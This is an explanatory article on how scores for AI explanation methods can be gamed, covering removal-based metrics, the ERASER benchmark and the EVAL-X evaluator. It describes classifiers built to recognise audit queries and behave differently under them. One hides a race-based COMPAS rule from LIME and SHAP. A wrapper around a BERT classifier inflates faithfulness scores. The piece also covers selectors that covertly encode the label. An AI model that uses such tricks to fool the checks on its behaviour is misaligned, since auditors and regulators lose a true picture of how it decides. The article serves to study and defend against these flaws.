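# How scores for AI explanations can be gamed, and the weaknesses of remove-and-retrain benchmarks

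## What explanation scores try to measure

An explanation score is a number that grades an explanation of an AI model's behaviour. A modern model computes its output from millions or billions of learned weights, and nobody can tell why it made a decision just by reading them. Researchers have built many methods to explain these decisions, but the methods often disagree, so researchers have also built automatic scores to decide which methods to trust. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of the field, lists 41 metrics from 362 sources.

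Most of these arguments are about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Gaming a score means raising it, intentionally or not, without making the explanation more faithful.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method gives each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how important it is to the model's output. The numbers for one input make up an attribution map, which people usually draw as a heatmap when the input is an image.

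The plain gradient is the simplest method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took a classifier's score S for one class, say "dog", and computed how fast S changes when each pixel changes by a tiny amount:

importance of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The trouble is that a feature can matter a great deal while the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the curve goes flat at x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

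importance of i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, and the path has length 2, so the input gets an importance of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The inputs' importances always add up to this rise, F(x) − F(x′).

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem, which is that gradients can change sharply between images that people can't tell apart. The method adds random noise to the image x, computes the map M, repeats this n times and averages the results: (1/n) Σ M(x + noise). The averaged maps look much cleaner, but they may not be more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the speckle in raw gradient maps might accurately show what the network does.

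LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes random subsets of the words or image patches, records the model's output f(z) for each altered version z, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original. Each coefficient of g is the importance of one word or patch.

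These methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order of importance, 0 means no relation). Each method measures importance relative to its own assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, so Sarpong and Commey do not conclude that the methods are broken. In their view, there is usually no answer to which map is correct until someone specifies those assumptions.

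### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. If the explanation stays the same but the model is replaced with one that decides differently, the explanation is just as plausible but no longer faithful.

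An explanation can also look implausible because the model itself is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME marked words like "Posting" and "Host" as important, though they have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could use it to tell the classes apart.

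An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were random.

Explanations of a model can't be checked against a known correct answer. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it. People can't supply the answer by marking the "right" pixels, because they would mark what a person would use. Some researchers have drawn boxes around the objects in photographs and measured how much of the importance falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of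 a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlights the leaf. If the network uses the leaf as a clue, scoring by a box around the butterfly penalises an accurate explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that perfect faithfulness is the wrong standard, since any explanation short of the whole model leaves something out. They want to measure how faithful an explanation is. This is reasonable, and it makes the scores matter more, because comparing degrees of faithfulness requires a way to measure them.

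### Scoring by removal

Researchers who lack an answer key can still run an experiment on the model. If an attribution map is right about which inputs matter, then taking those inputs away should change the output a lot. A removal-based metric turns this into a number:

score = f(x) − f(x without its top k features)

Suppose a sentiment classifier is 95% confident that the review "I like this movie" is positive. An attribution map can be scored by how much this confidence drops when the map's top-ranked word is removed. One map ranks "like" first. Removing it leaves "I this movie" and lowers confidence to 55%, so the map scores 0.40. Another map ranks "movie" first. Removing it leaves "I like this" and lowers confidence to 93%, so the map scores 0.02. If removing either "I" or "this" lowers confidence by one percentage point, a map that picks its top word at random scores 0.11 on average.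 A method that can't beat this random baseline gives no evidence that it reflects how the model works.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, built an early version of this test for images. They replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values, starting with the most relevant, until they had overwritten 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture. The score was the fall in the classifier's output, averaged over the steps and over 5,040 images. Others do the reverse, keeping only the top features to check whether the output is preserved. For text, the two tests are called comprehensiveness (remove the important words) and sufficiency (keep only those words).

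Deleting a word from a text is easy, but an image network needs a value for every pixel, so any pixels removed must be replaced. The rule for choosing the replacement is called imputation. Common choices are black, the average colour, a blur and random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that changing only the replacement changed how the methods ranked.

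They also proved that this happens for a very simple model, a weighted sum of the inputs. Setting input i to zero subtracts wᵢxᵢ from the output, so methods that rank inputs by weight times value, such as Integrated Gradients, score best. Adding random noise to input i instead changes the output by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. Since the model and the maps are the same in both cases, it is hard to see how both rankings of the methods could reflect faithfulness.

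### Distribution shift

A photograph with a hundred squares of static in it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Such a difference between training and test data is called distribution shift, and models often behave erratically under it. This makes removal scores ambiguous. Confidence may fall because the removed pixels mattered or because the network is reacting to the damage. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 as a reason to rely on mathematical requirements instead of experiments.

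*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical scan classifier whose output moves towards "healthy" when researchers mask regions unrelated to the tumour, even though the tumour is still visible. Under a removal score, those regions would count as important. Picard and colleagues gave a classifier images made only of filler, and for most fillers it confidently named a class, even though the images were supposed to be blank.

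In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think the usual objection is slightly off. For a single trained model, they say, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the output. They worry instead about what determines the model's response to the damaged input. Suppose a network learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and "removing" a word means replacing it with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for the placeholder. No training example shaped that output, so it reflects accidents such as the random starting weights. This seems right, but the metric still has a problem, because part of the score comes from something other than what the model learned about the input.

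Two obvious repairs involve training. Hase and colleagues train the model from the start on a mixture of whole texts and texts with random words missing, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Hooker and colleagues instead train a new model on the damaged data, a procedure they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

### Measuring information

Talk of removal assumes that information leaves the input along with the pixels. Whether it does is a question with a mathematical form. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits:

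I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)

where H stands for uncertainty. Say Ann tosses a fair coin and hides it from Ben. Ben faces two equally likely outcomes, which is one bit of uncertainty. If Carol saw the coin and truthfully tells him "heads", his uncertainty falls to zero, so Carol's report carries one bit about the coin. If Carol tosses a coin of her own and reports that, Ben learns nothing and the mutual information is zero. If she reports Ann's coin but misreads it at random 11% of the time, Ben is left with about half a bit of uncertainty, and her report is worth the other half.

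Suppose instead that Carol always lies. Her report still carries a full bit, because Ben can reverse it once he knows she always lies. Mutual information measures how much someone could work out from a signal, whether or not the signal is honest or anyone uses it. A clue to an image's class therefore counts even if the model under study doesn't use it at all, and a newly trained model might well pick it up.

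If Carol tells Dave, who never saw the coin, and Dave tells Ben, Dave's report cannot carry more information about the coin than Carol's did. This rule is called the data processing inequality. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) applies it to attribution maps. Like Dave, someone who edits a finished map without consulting the model or the data again cannot add information about the model. If the edit raises the score, it does so for some other reason.

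### Goodhart's law and the leaderboard

Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Explanation methods have had public leaderboards for some years. *OpenXAI* (2022), for example, combined datasets, metrics and rankings in one open-source package and invited new methods. A developer might try twenty variants of a method and publish the one with the best removal score. If that score partly reflects faithfulness and partly how a network reacts to grey patches, the winning variant will tend to be good at some mixture of the two, and the developer, who has not cheated, may never find out.

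Schuff and colleagues looked for the effect on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a question-answering test in which systems must also pick out the sentences that support their answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by how closely their answers and sentences match those chosen by humans. The researchers had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, then tracked how well the leaderboard score agreed with the ratings over a sliding 12-month window. Agreement fell from moderately positive to weak, and for some ratings it became negative. This decline was measured on a leaderboard where people were really competing, but the evidence is thin, with only ten real systems and five raters for each, and the raters judged qualities such as helpfulness rather than faithfulness.

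None of this shows that anyone deliberately gamed a score. Three claims need different evidence: that a score could be gamed, that it responds to the wrong thing without anyone manipulating it, and that someone has gamed it. Picard and colleagues, for instance, established that a researcher could choose the filler that makes a favourite method score well, but not that any researcher has done so.

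### Fooling an explanation and fooling its score

There is an older and better-known kind of manipulation, in which the target is the explanation itself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, presented at a conference in 2020, attacked LIME and a relative of it, SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Both methods work by querying the model on altered inputs, and altered inputs are easy to recognise. So the attackers built a classifier with two modes:

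e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

They tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The hidden rule f predicted reoffending from race alone, and the decoy ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant, and the attack on SHAP displaced race from the top rank for 84% of them. On real defendants, the classifier built to fool LIME agreed with f every time, and the one built to fool SHAP agreed 91% of the time. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detect the bias substantially better.

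Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, distinguish manipulating explanations from manipulating their benchmark scores. They exploited the same weakness, that a model can tell an altered input from a real one, to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the explanations. A regulator who believes the doctored LIME output is wrong about one classifier, while a researcher who believes an inflated score is wrong about an explanation method and may go on to use it on models that nobody has tampered with.

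## A wrapper that raises text-explanation scores without changing the explanations

In 2023, Hsia and colleagues attacked ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues had introduced in 2019. In ERASER, an explanation is a set of highlighted words in the input, and two metrics measure how faithful the highlighting is by removing words. Hsia and colleagues raised the combined score on one dataset to its maximum while keeping the highlighted words the same and the classifier's predictions almost exactly the same.

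### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Call the whole text x, the highlighted words e, and the text without them x∖e. Let p be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for the whole text. The two scores are:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖e)

sufficiency = p(e) − p(x)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence, and sufficiency is high when those words alone keep its confidence high. Many papers define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so that lower is better, but Hsia and colleagues flip it so that higher is better for both metrics.

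Their example is the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A classifier is 70% confident that the review is positive, and the explanation highlights "like", "acting", "is" and "great". Deleting those words leaves "I this movie. The" and lowers confidence to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Given only the highlighted words, the classifier is 80% confident, so sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

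When the two formulas are added, p(x) cancels:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = p(e) − p(x∖e)

Both terms on the right are confidences between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model's confidence in the class is 1 when its input is just the highlighted words and 0 when those words are removed. In the example the sum is 0.4.

### How the wrapper works

Masked texts are easy to spot. A review cut to a tenth of its words reads like a list, and one missing its key words has gaps in its grammar. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network, the detector, to recognise these differences.

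The detector sorts inputs into 2|Y| + 1 cases, where |Y| is the number of classes. One case is a whole text. Each class adds two more, one for texts reduced to their highlighted words and one for texts with those words removed, so a film-review classifier with two classes needs five cases. Both scores depend on the class predicted for the whole text, but an input like "I this movie. The" contains only part of it, so the detector has to guess the class.

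To create training data for the detector, the researchers ran the classifier and the explanation method over the training set. They kept three versions of each text: the whole text, only the highlighted words, and the text with the highlighted words removed. They attached the predicted class to the two masked versions. They trained a new detector for each pairing of a classifier with an explanation method.

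The wrapper is a few lines of code around the original classifier:

- If the detector finds a whole text, return the original classifier's output.
- If it finds only the highlighted words of a text classified as positive, return 100% positive.
- If it finds a positive text with the highlighted words removed, return 0% positive.

The wrapper treats negative texts the same way, with the classes swapped. In the example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7 and sufficiency from 0.1 to 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, so their sum is now 1.

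### What the attack achieved

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets: film reviews (Movies), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), reading comprehension (MultiRC), fact-checking (FEVER) and reports of clinical trials (Evidence Inference). The classifiers and detectors were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. Each explanation was the top-ranked 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words). The explanation methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, a random baseline, and attention, which ranks tokens by the weight the network gives each one.

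Comprehensiveness on two of the datasets came out as follows:

| Explanation | Movies, original | Movies, wrapped | MultiRC, original | MultiRC, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

On Movies, the classifier's F1, a measure of how well it classifies, stayed at 92.4 throughout. On MultiRC, it fell by up to 1.1 points because the detector sometimes misclassifies a whole text as a masked one. The detector recognised 99% of whole texts, averaged over all datasets and methods.

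Random highlighting gives the most damaging result, because it uses no information about the model. On MultiRC, it scores 0.75 with the wrapper, while the best method without the wrapper scores 0.31, and F1 is unchanged at 71.4. On Movies, the corresponding scores are 0.65 and 0.38, but the 0.65 is doubtful. Hsia and colleagues print identical random scores for Movies and BoolQ, and the numbers don't fit their own chart of the classifier's confidence on Movies, so they probably belong to BoolQ.

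Sufficiency had less room to rise. On Movies, the highlighted words alone already gave the classifier 85.8% confidence on average. But on BoolQ, the wrapper raised LIME's combined score from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00.

The detector was also most accurate there, at 99.8%. Its accuracy elsewhere ranged from 77.5% to 99.3%, and on Movies from 85.0% to 93.7%. On Evidence Inference, the detector for random explanations was right only 78.6% of the time, but comprehensiveness still rose from 0.05 to 0.65.

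Hsia and colleagues gamed these scores openly, to show that it could be done. Their experiment is not evidence that anyone has secretly used such a wrapper in a real benchmark submission. They note that the attack depends on recognising masked texts, so it might fail against an explanation method whose masked texts look natural.

### Is the score wrong about the wrapped model?

A defender of the scores could reply that they are correct, because the wrapped system does lose all its confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so 0.7 is an accurate measurement of that system. Hase and colleagues' point about single trained models also applies here, since only the words changed between the two queries.

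This is true, but we can no longer learn from the measurement which words matter. A wrapped system loses confidence because words are missing, and a detector trained on random deletions works about as well as any other. When every method has its own wrapper, random highlighting on MultiRC scores better than attention and Integrated Gradients and almost as well as LIME. People also want an explanation of what the system does with whole texts. For whole texts, the wrapper passes on the original classifier's output, so it does not make a poor explanation any better.

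A better defense is that the attack requires control of the model. If a benchmark supplies one fixed model and people submit only explanation methods, they can't add a wrapper. But researchers also use these scores to compare models. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) describes how they apply one explanation method to two models and treat the model with the higher average score as more interpretable. Its experiments showed that models react differently to masking, which undermines the comparison.

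Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that this goes wrong even when nobody interferes with anything. They take two models that just add up four inputs:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When every input is 1, both models output 1. The true importance of each input is its weight, so the weights are a perfect explanation of each model. Their version of comprehensiveness removes the inputs one at a time, most important first, and averages the drops in output. For f₁ the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For f₂ they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because f₂ relies on fewer inputs.

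Real language models differ by much more than this. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest score any explanation could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly as good as possible for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models.

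Their remedy is to rescale each score by what is possible for that model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In their experiments with twelve models, this changed which models looked most faithful. It would give some protection against a wrapper, because the formula would fail in a way an evaluator would notice. If the detector reacts to any missing word, every order of removal gives the same score, so the highest and lowest possible scores are equal and the formula divides by zero.

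Changing the model can also raise scores without a detector or any intent to deceive. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds a term to the training objective that rewards an image classifier for being confident on the full input and losing confidence as the top-ranked features are removed. The score would rise whether the resulting model relies on fewer features or has learned to react strongly to deletions.

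### Training the model on masked text

Two years before the wrapper attack, Hase and colleagues proposed their repair, which is to train the model on masked texts as well as whole ones. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The model therefore learns to handle incomplete texts before anyone scores an explanation.

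The extra training greatly reduced the problem of unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers deleted random words, models with this training were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The choice of filler also made almost no difference to their accuracy, while it could change an ordinary model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

The scores mostly got worse. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points of confidence to 36 on BoolQ, and from 34 to 22 on FEVER. Hase and colleagues explain that when removing words produces inputs unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme. They warn against preferring the ordinary model because it looks "more easily explained". Edin and colleagues count this study among the eleven they criticize for comparing scores across models, but the criticism does little to weaken this conclusion, because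 the conclusion is that the scores depend on how the model was trained.

Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the repair removes the influence of random starting weights. The repair also has to happen during training, so someone who wants to explain an existing model must first alter it, and the explanation then describes the altered model. Nor does the repair stop a deliberate attack, because the wrapper overrides the inner classifier's output on masked text, however well that classifier has learned to handle such text. The repair protects honest researchers from accidental errors, but to prevent deliberate gaming, the evaluator would have to train the model herself or inspect the code.

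Using a separate evaluator model trained on masked text does not solve the problem either, since Hsia and colleagues gamed a metric of that kind, EVAL-X, in the same paper. For images, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth train the classifier on pictures with one patch deleted, then check whether deleting the patches rated most important causes the largest drops in the classifier's output (*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*). *F-Fidelity* (2024) also tries to make removal tests more robust.

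### Searching for the explanation with the best score

The wrapper leaves the explanation alone and changes the model. The opposite approach leaves the model alone and searches for whichever explanation scores best.

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, did this for images. Their main test divides a photograph into 49 square patches. An attribution map ranks the patches by importance, and the deletion test removes them one by one and adds up the classifier's confidence at each step. The total should be low when the most important patches are removed first and high when the least important are removed first. The score is the difference between the two totals.

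Only the order of the patches affects this score, so finding the best attribution map means finding the best of 49! orders, roughly 6 × 10⁶², which is too many to try. Wang and Wang instead use simulated annealing, which starts with one order, swaps two patches, and keeps the swap if the score improves. It occasionally keeps a swap that doesn't improve the score, to avoid getting stuck. They repeat this 5,000 times. With only 16 patches, they could calculate a limit that no order can beat, and the search came very close to it.

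They named the method TRACE and compared it with eight existing attribution methods on six image networks, using three different fillers. TRACE scored higher than every existing method in all 18 combinations of network and filler, with between about 1.7 and 2.7 times the score of the best competitor. On ResNet-18 with black filler, for example, it scored 31.7 and the best existing method scored 16.2.

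Whether these maps are also the most faithful depends on which version of the test the search optimizes. Wang and Wang ran one search only for deletion orders that destroy confidence quickly. The patches it left until last should have been unimportant, but deleting them first also made confidence collapse quickly. The search had apparently found a fast way to disrupt the image, not what the classifier relied on. The maps also became noisier as the patches got smaller. A search for orders that preserve confidence had less of this problem, and a search on the combined score did well on both tests. Wang and Wang therefore recommend large patches and advise against relying on most-important-first deletion alone.

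TRACE's developers present it as a faithful explanation method because it is tied directly to the model's output, but they also call its success a warning and ask of the best-scoring explanation, "is that the desired explanation?" In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, presented in 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues take the result as proof that optimised orders depart from the purpose of explaining a model. The evidence supports this for the search that only destroys the model's confidence, but it is much weaker for the combined version.

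The text experiments are more favourable to searching. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency together. Their beam search tries each word as the most important one, keeps the 100 best candidates, tries every possible second word for each of these, and continues until all the words have a rank. On film-review sentences it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random explanations, and it ran slightly faster than LIME. (These figures average over every number of removed words, so they can't be compared with those from ERASER.)

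One objection to searching for the best score is that Goodhart's law will apply, and Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways. Their explanations also did well on most other removal-based metrics, and the scores held up when they added noise to the word ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because the other metrics rest on the same idea and could share the same faults.

Their best test avoids this problem by planting a known answer. They replaced the reviews' labels with coin flips, inserted words such as "terrible" or "excellent" to match the new labels, and trained a classifier on the altered reviews. The inserted words were the only useful clue, so a faithful explanation should highlight them. Both the search and LIME found all of them. With longer insertions, the search beat LIME in one variant (92% of the planted words against 84%) and lost in another (67% against 72%). When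 the clue was a pattern of small word substitutions, the search did as well as LIME or slightly worse. Optimising the score therefore didn't visibly harm the explanations, but scoring higher than LIME didn't make them more accurate either.

Hase and colleagues recommend searching if the model has had their masked training. On BoolQ, their search beat LIME by 73 points to 52 before that training and by 48 to 36 after it. Even a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons.

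Much of this disagreement is about what "important" means. If the important words are those whose removal changes the output most, the best-scoring explanation is the correct one and there is nothing to game. Zhou and Shah are close to this view, and ask why anyone who trusts a metric would use an explanation method that doesn't optimise it. But if the important words are the ones the model used when it read the intact text, the removal score is only indirect evidence, and a search can find words that score well even though the model didn't use them. Most people mean the second when they ask why a model made a decision. In that sense, an explanation found by search needs to be checked with something other than the score it was built to maximise, as Zhou and Shah did with their planted words.

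### Use in 2025 and 2026

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency remain standard, and researchers now apply them to much larger models than BERT. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for six language models. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uses a variant that counts how often the prediction changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences from a prompt and checks whether the model still generates the same statement. A model can often produce something plausible from memory, which limits how much any removal can show.

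Many of these studies use published models such as Llama and Qwen, which makes a hidden wrapper unlikely, but the accidental problems remain. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs close variants of both tests by setting the numbers that represent each removed token to zero. In 2021, Hase and colleagues found that this was one of the more disruptive ways to delete a word from BERT's input, with accuracy up to 10 points lower than with BERT's own mask token.

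The two scores can also favour different methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tests softened versions of both scores on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper's own method came first on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency, and the paper argues against judging faithfulness by a single number.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) also compares models. It studies whether removing attention layers from a language model makes its explanations less faithful, measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency at the top 10% to 50% of tokens. Removing layers can change the range of possible scores as well as the faithfulness of the explanations, and the two effects are hard to separate without the kind of normalisation that Edin and colleagues propose.

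## Explanations that smuggle in the answer

The ERASER wrapper needed an extra network to recognise masked texts, but an empty explanation can also get a high score without anyone intending it. This can happen when a system trains the explanation method and the classifier together. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words serve as the explanation, and if the predictor is accurate, people conclude that the selector found the words that matter.

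Hsia and colleagues give an example of this failure in which the selector picks a full stop when it judges a review positive and a comma when it judges it negative. The predictor only has to learn which punctuation mark goes with which label. It will be as accurate as the selector, but a user who sees a highlighted comma learns nothing from it. Researchers call it encoding when the choice of words conveys the label regardless of what the words mean.

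### How training produces a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that joint training actually favours encoding. Systems of this type adjust the selector and the predictor together to maximise, on average,

log(predicted probability of the correct label) − λ × (number of selected features)

where λ is the price of each feature. (One well-known system, L2X, sets a fixed limit on the number of features instead.) The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the label itself and pass it on through its choice. This takes very few features, so the formula rewards it. The researchers proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty never selects more than one feature per input.

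L2X did much the same on images of handwritten digits. Limited to a single pixel per image, it classified 96.0% of them correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw all 784 pixels. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but L2X can signal the answer by which pixel it selects. This behavior was an unintended result of training the system to predict well from few pixels.

Encoding can also be partial. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain who are tested for troponin, a sign of heart injury, in the blood. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the scan, then show the predictor only that scan. The type of scan indicates whether troponin was abnormal, so the predictor can do without the troponin level, and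 the explanation leaves out a measurement that mattered for every patient.

### An evaluator that doesn't know the code

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which tests the explanation on a separate model that had no chance to learn the code. They train this evaluator to predict the true label from inputs in which each feature has an independent 50% chance of being hidden. The pattern of hidden features is unrelated to the label during training, so the evaluator has to rely on the values it can see. They then give it only the features that the explanation selects and measure its accuracy, called eACC. An eACC far below the original system's accuracy is a warning sign that the selection itself encodes the answer.

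For L2X's single pixels, eACC was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Another jointly trained system, INVASE, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. On chest X-rays that showed either an enlarged heart or a normal one, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. The researchers also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks, as the evaluator does. REAL-X fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% on the digits. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four systems on 50 X-rays and almost always put REAL-X first, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

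EVAL-X was much less sensitive to partial encoding. In one simulated dataset, an eleventh input determined which of the other ten mattered, as troponin does in the hospital example. L2X selected this input only 24.3% of the time and REAL-X selected it every time, but their eACCs were nearly equal, at 68.4% and 68.6%. L2X's eACC was also slightly higher than its original accuracy of 67.1%, so no drop in accuracy revealed the encoding.

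### Two attacks on EVAL-X

In 2023, Hsia and colleagues set out to build explanations that encode the label but still pass the test. They used film reviews and a BERT classifier with 92.5% accuracy. Both methods take the classifier's predicted label and choose words to match it, without looking at how the classifier reached its prediction.

The simpler attack counts words. For each token in the review, it computes

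likelihood ratio = frequency under the predicted label ÷ frequency under the other label

using the training reviews, and it highlights the tokens with the highest ratios. If "dull" were six times as frequent in negative reviews as in positive ones, it would have a ratio of 6 whenever the classifier predicted "negative".

In the other attack, an attacker with the evaluator's weights tries the review's tokens one at a time until one makes the evaluator output the predicted label. A single token is then enough for eACC to equal the classifier's accuracy. Attackers without the weights can train their own copies of the evaluator, because the training procedure is public and the data are the classifier's own training set. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and combined their votes.

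| Tokens shown | eACC, likelihood ratio | eACC, copies of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 77.6% | not reported |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 20 | 89.4% | not reported |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

Whether these explanations pass depends on what counts as a sharp fall. Hsia and colleagues chose their own cut-off of 10 points, which here means an eACC of 82.5%. With this cut-off, EVAL-X still catches the likelihood-ratio attack at one and five tokens. At ten tokens the attack passes by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation of about 5 points in eACC between evaluators trained from different random starts. A cut-off of 5 points would catch the attack at ten tokens but not at twenty.

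The copies do better with a single token. The full system's accuracy was 89.0% there, because the predictor sometimes fails to decode the label from the token, so the fall to 84.0% is only 5 points. This is a serious problem for a test whose best-known success was catching a one-pixel code. The copies fail at ten tokens and pass again at fifty or more, so this attack is less reliable than the one that counts words.

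### Are the highlighted words real evidence?

A defender of EVAL-X could argue that the likelihood-ratio attack by Hsia and colleagues deserves its high score because it is a crude but reasonable explanation method. Words that are far more common in negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative. The defender would add that the evaluator never learned a private code, so if it can classify a review from ten words, those words must be informative.

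I think most of this is right, but it only supports using EVAL-X to measure evidence for the label. Imagine two classifiers that give every review the same label. One relies on the adjectives, and the other on a star rating printed at the end. The attack uses only the text, the predicted label and the word counts, so it highlights the same words for both classifiers and gets the same eACC. Those words can't faithfully explain both classifiers, but EVAL-X can't detect the difference because it never queries the classifier. Hsia and colleagues make the related point that EVAL-X is more about justifying the label than explaining the model.

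The defence also works less well against the attack with copies, which accepts any token that produces the right output. The token might be "awful", or it might be a neutral word that produces that output only because of a quirk in the evaluator.

Even genuine evidence can mislead when someone selects it to fit a conclusion. If a review is mixed and the classifier labels it positive, the likelihood-ratio attack selects words typical of positive reviews and leaves out the complaints. With a hundred tokens, eACC almost exactly matches the classifier's accuracy, as we would expect if the selected words lead the evaluator to the predicted label even when the prediction is wrong.

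### Label leakage in ordinary attribution maps

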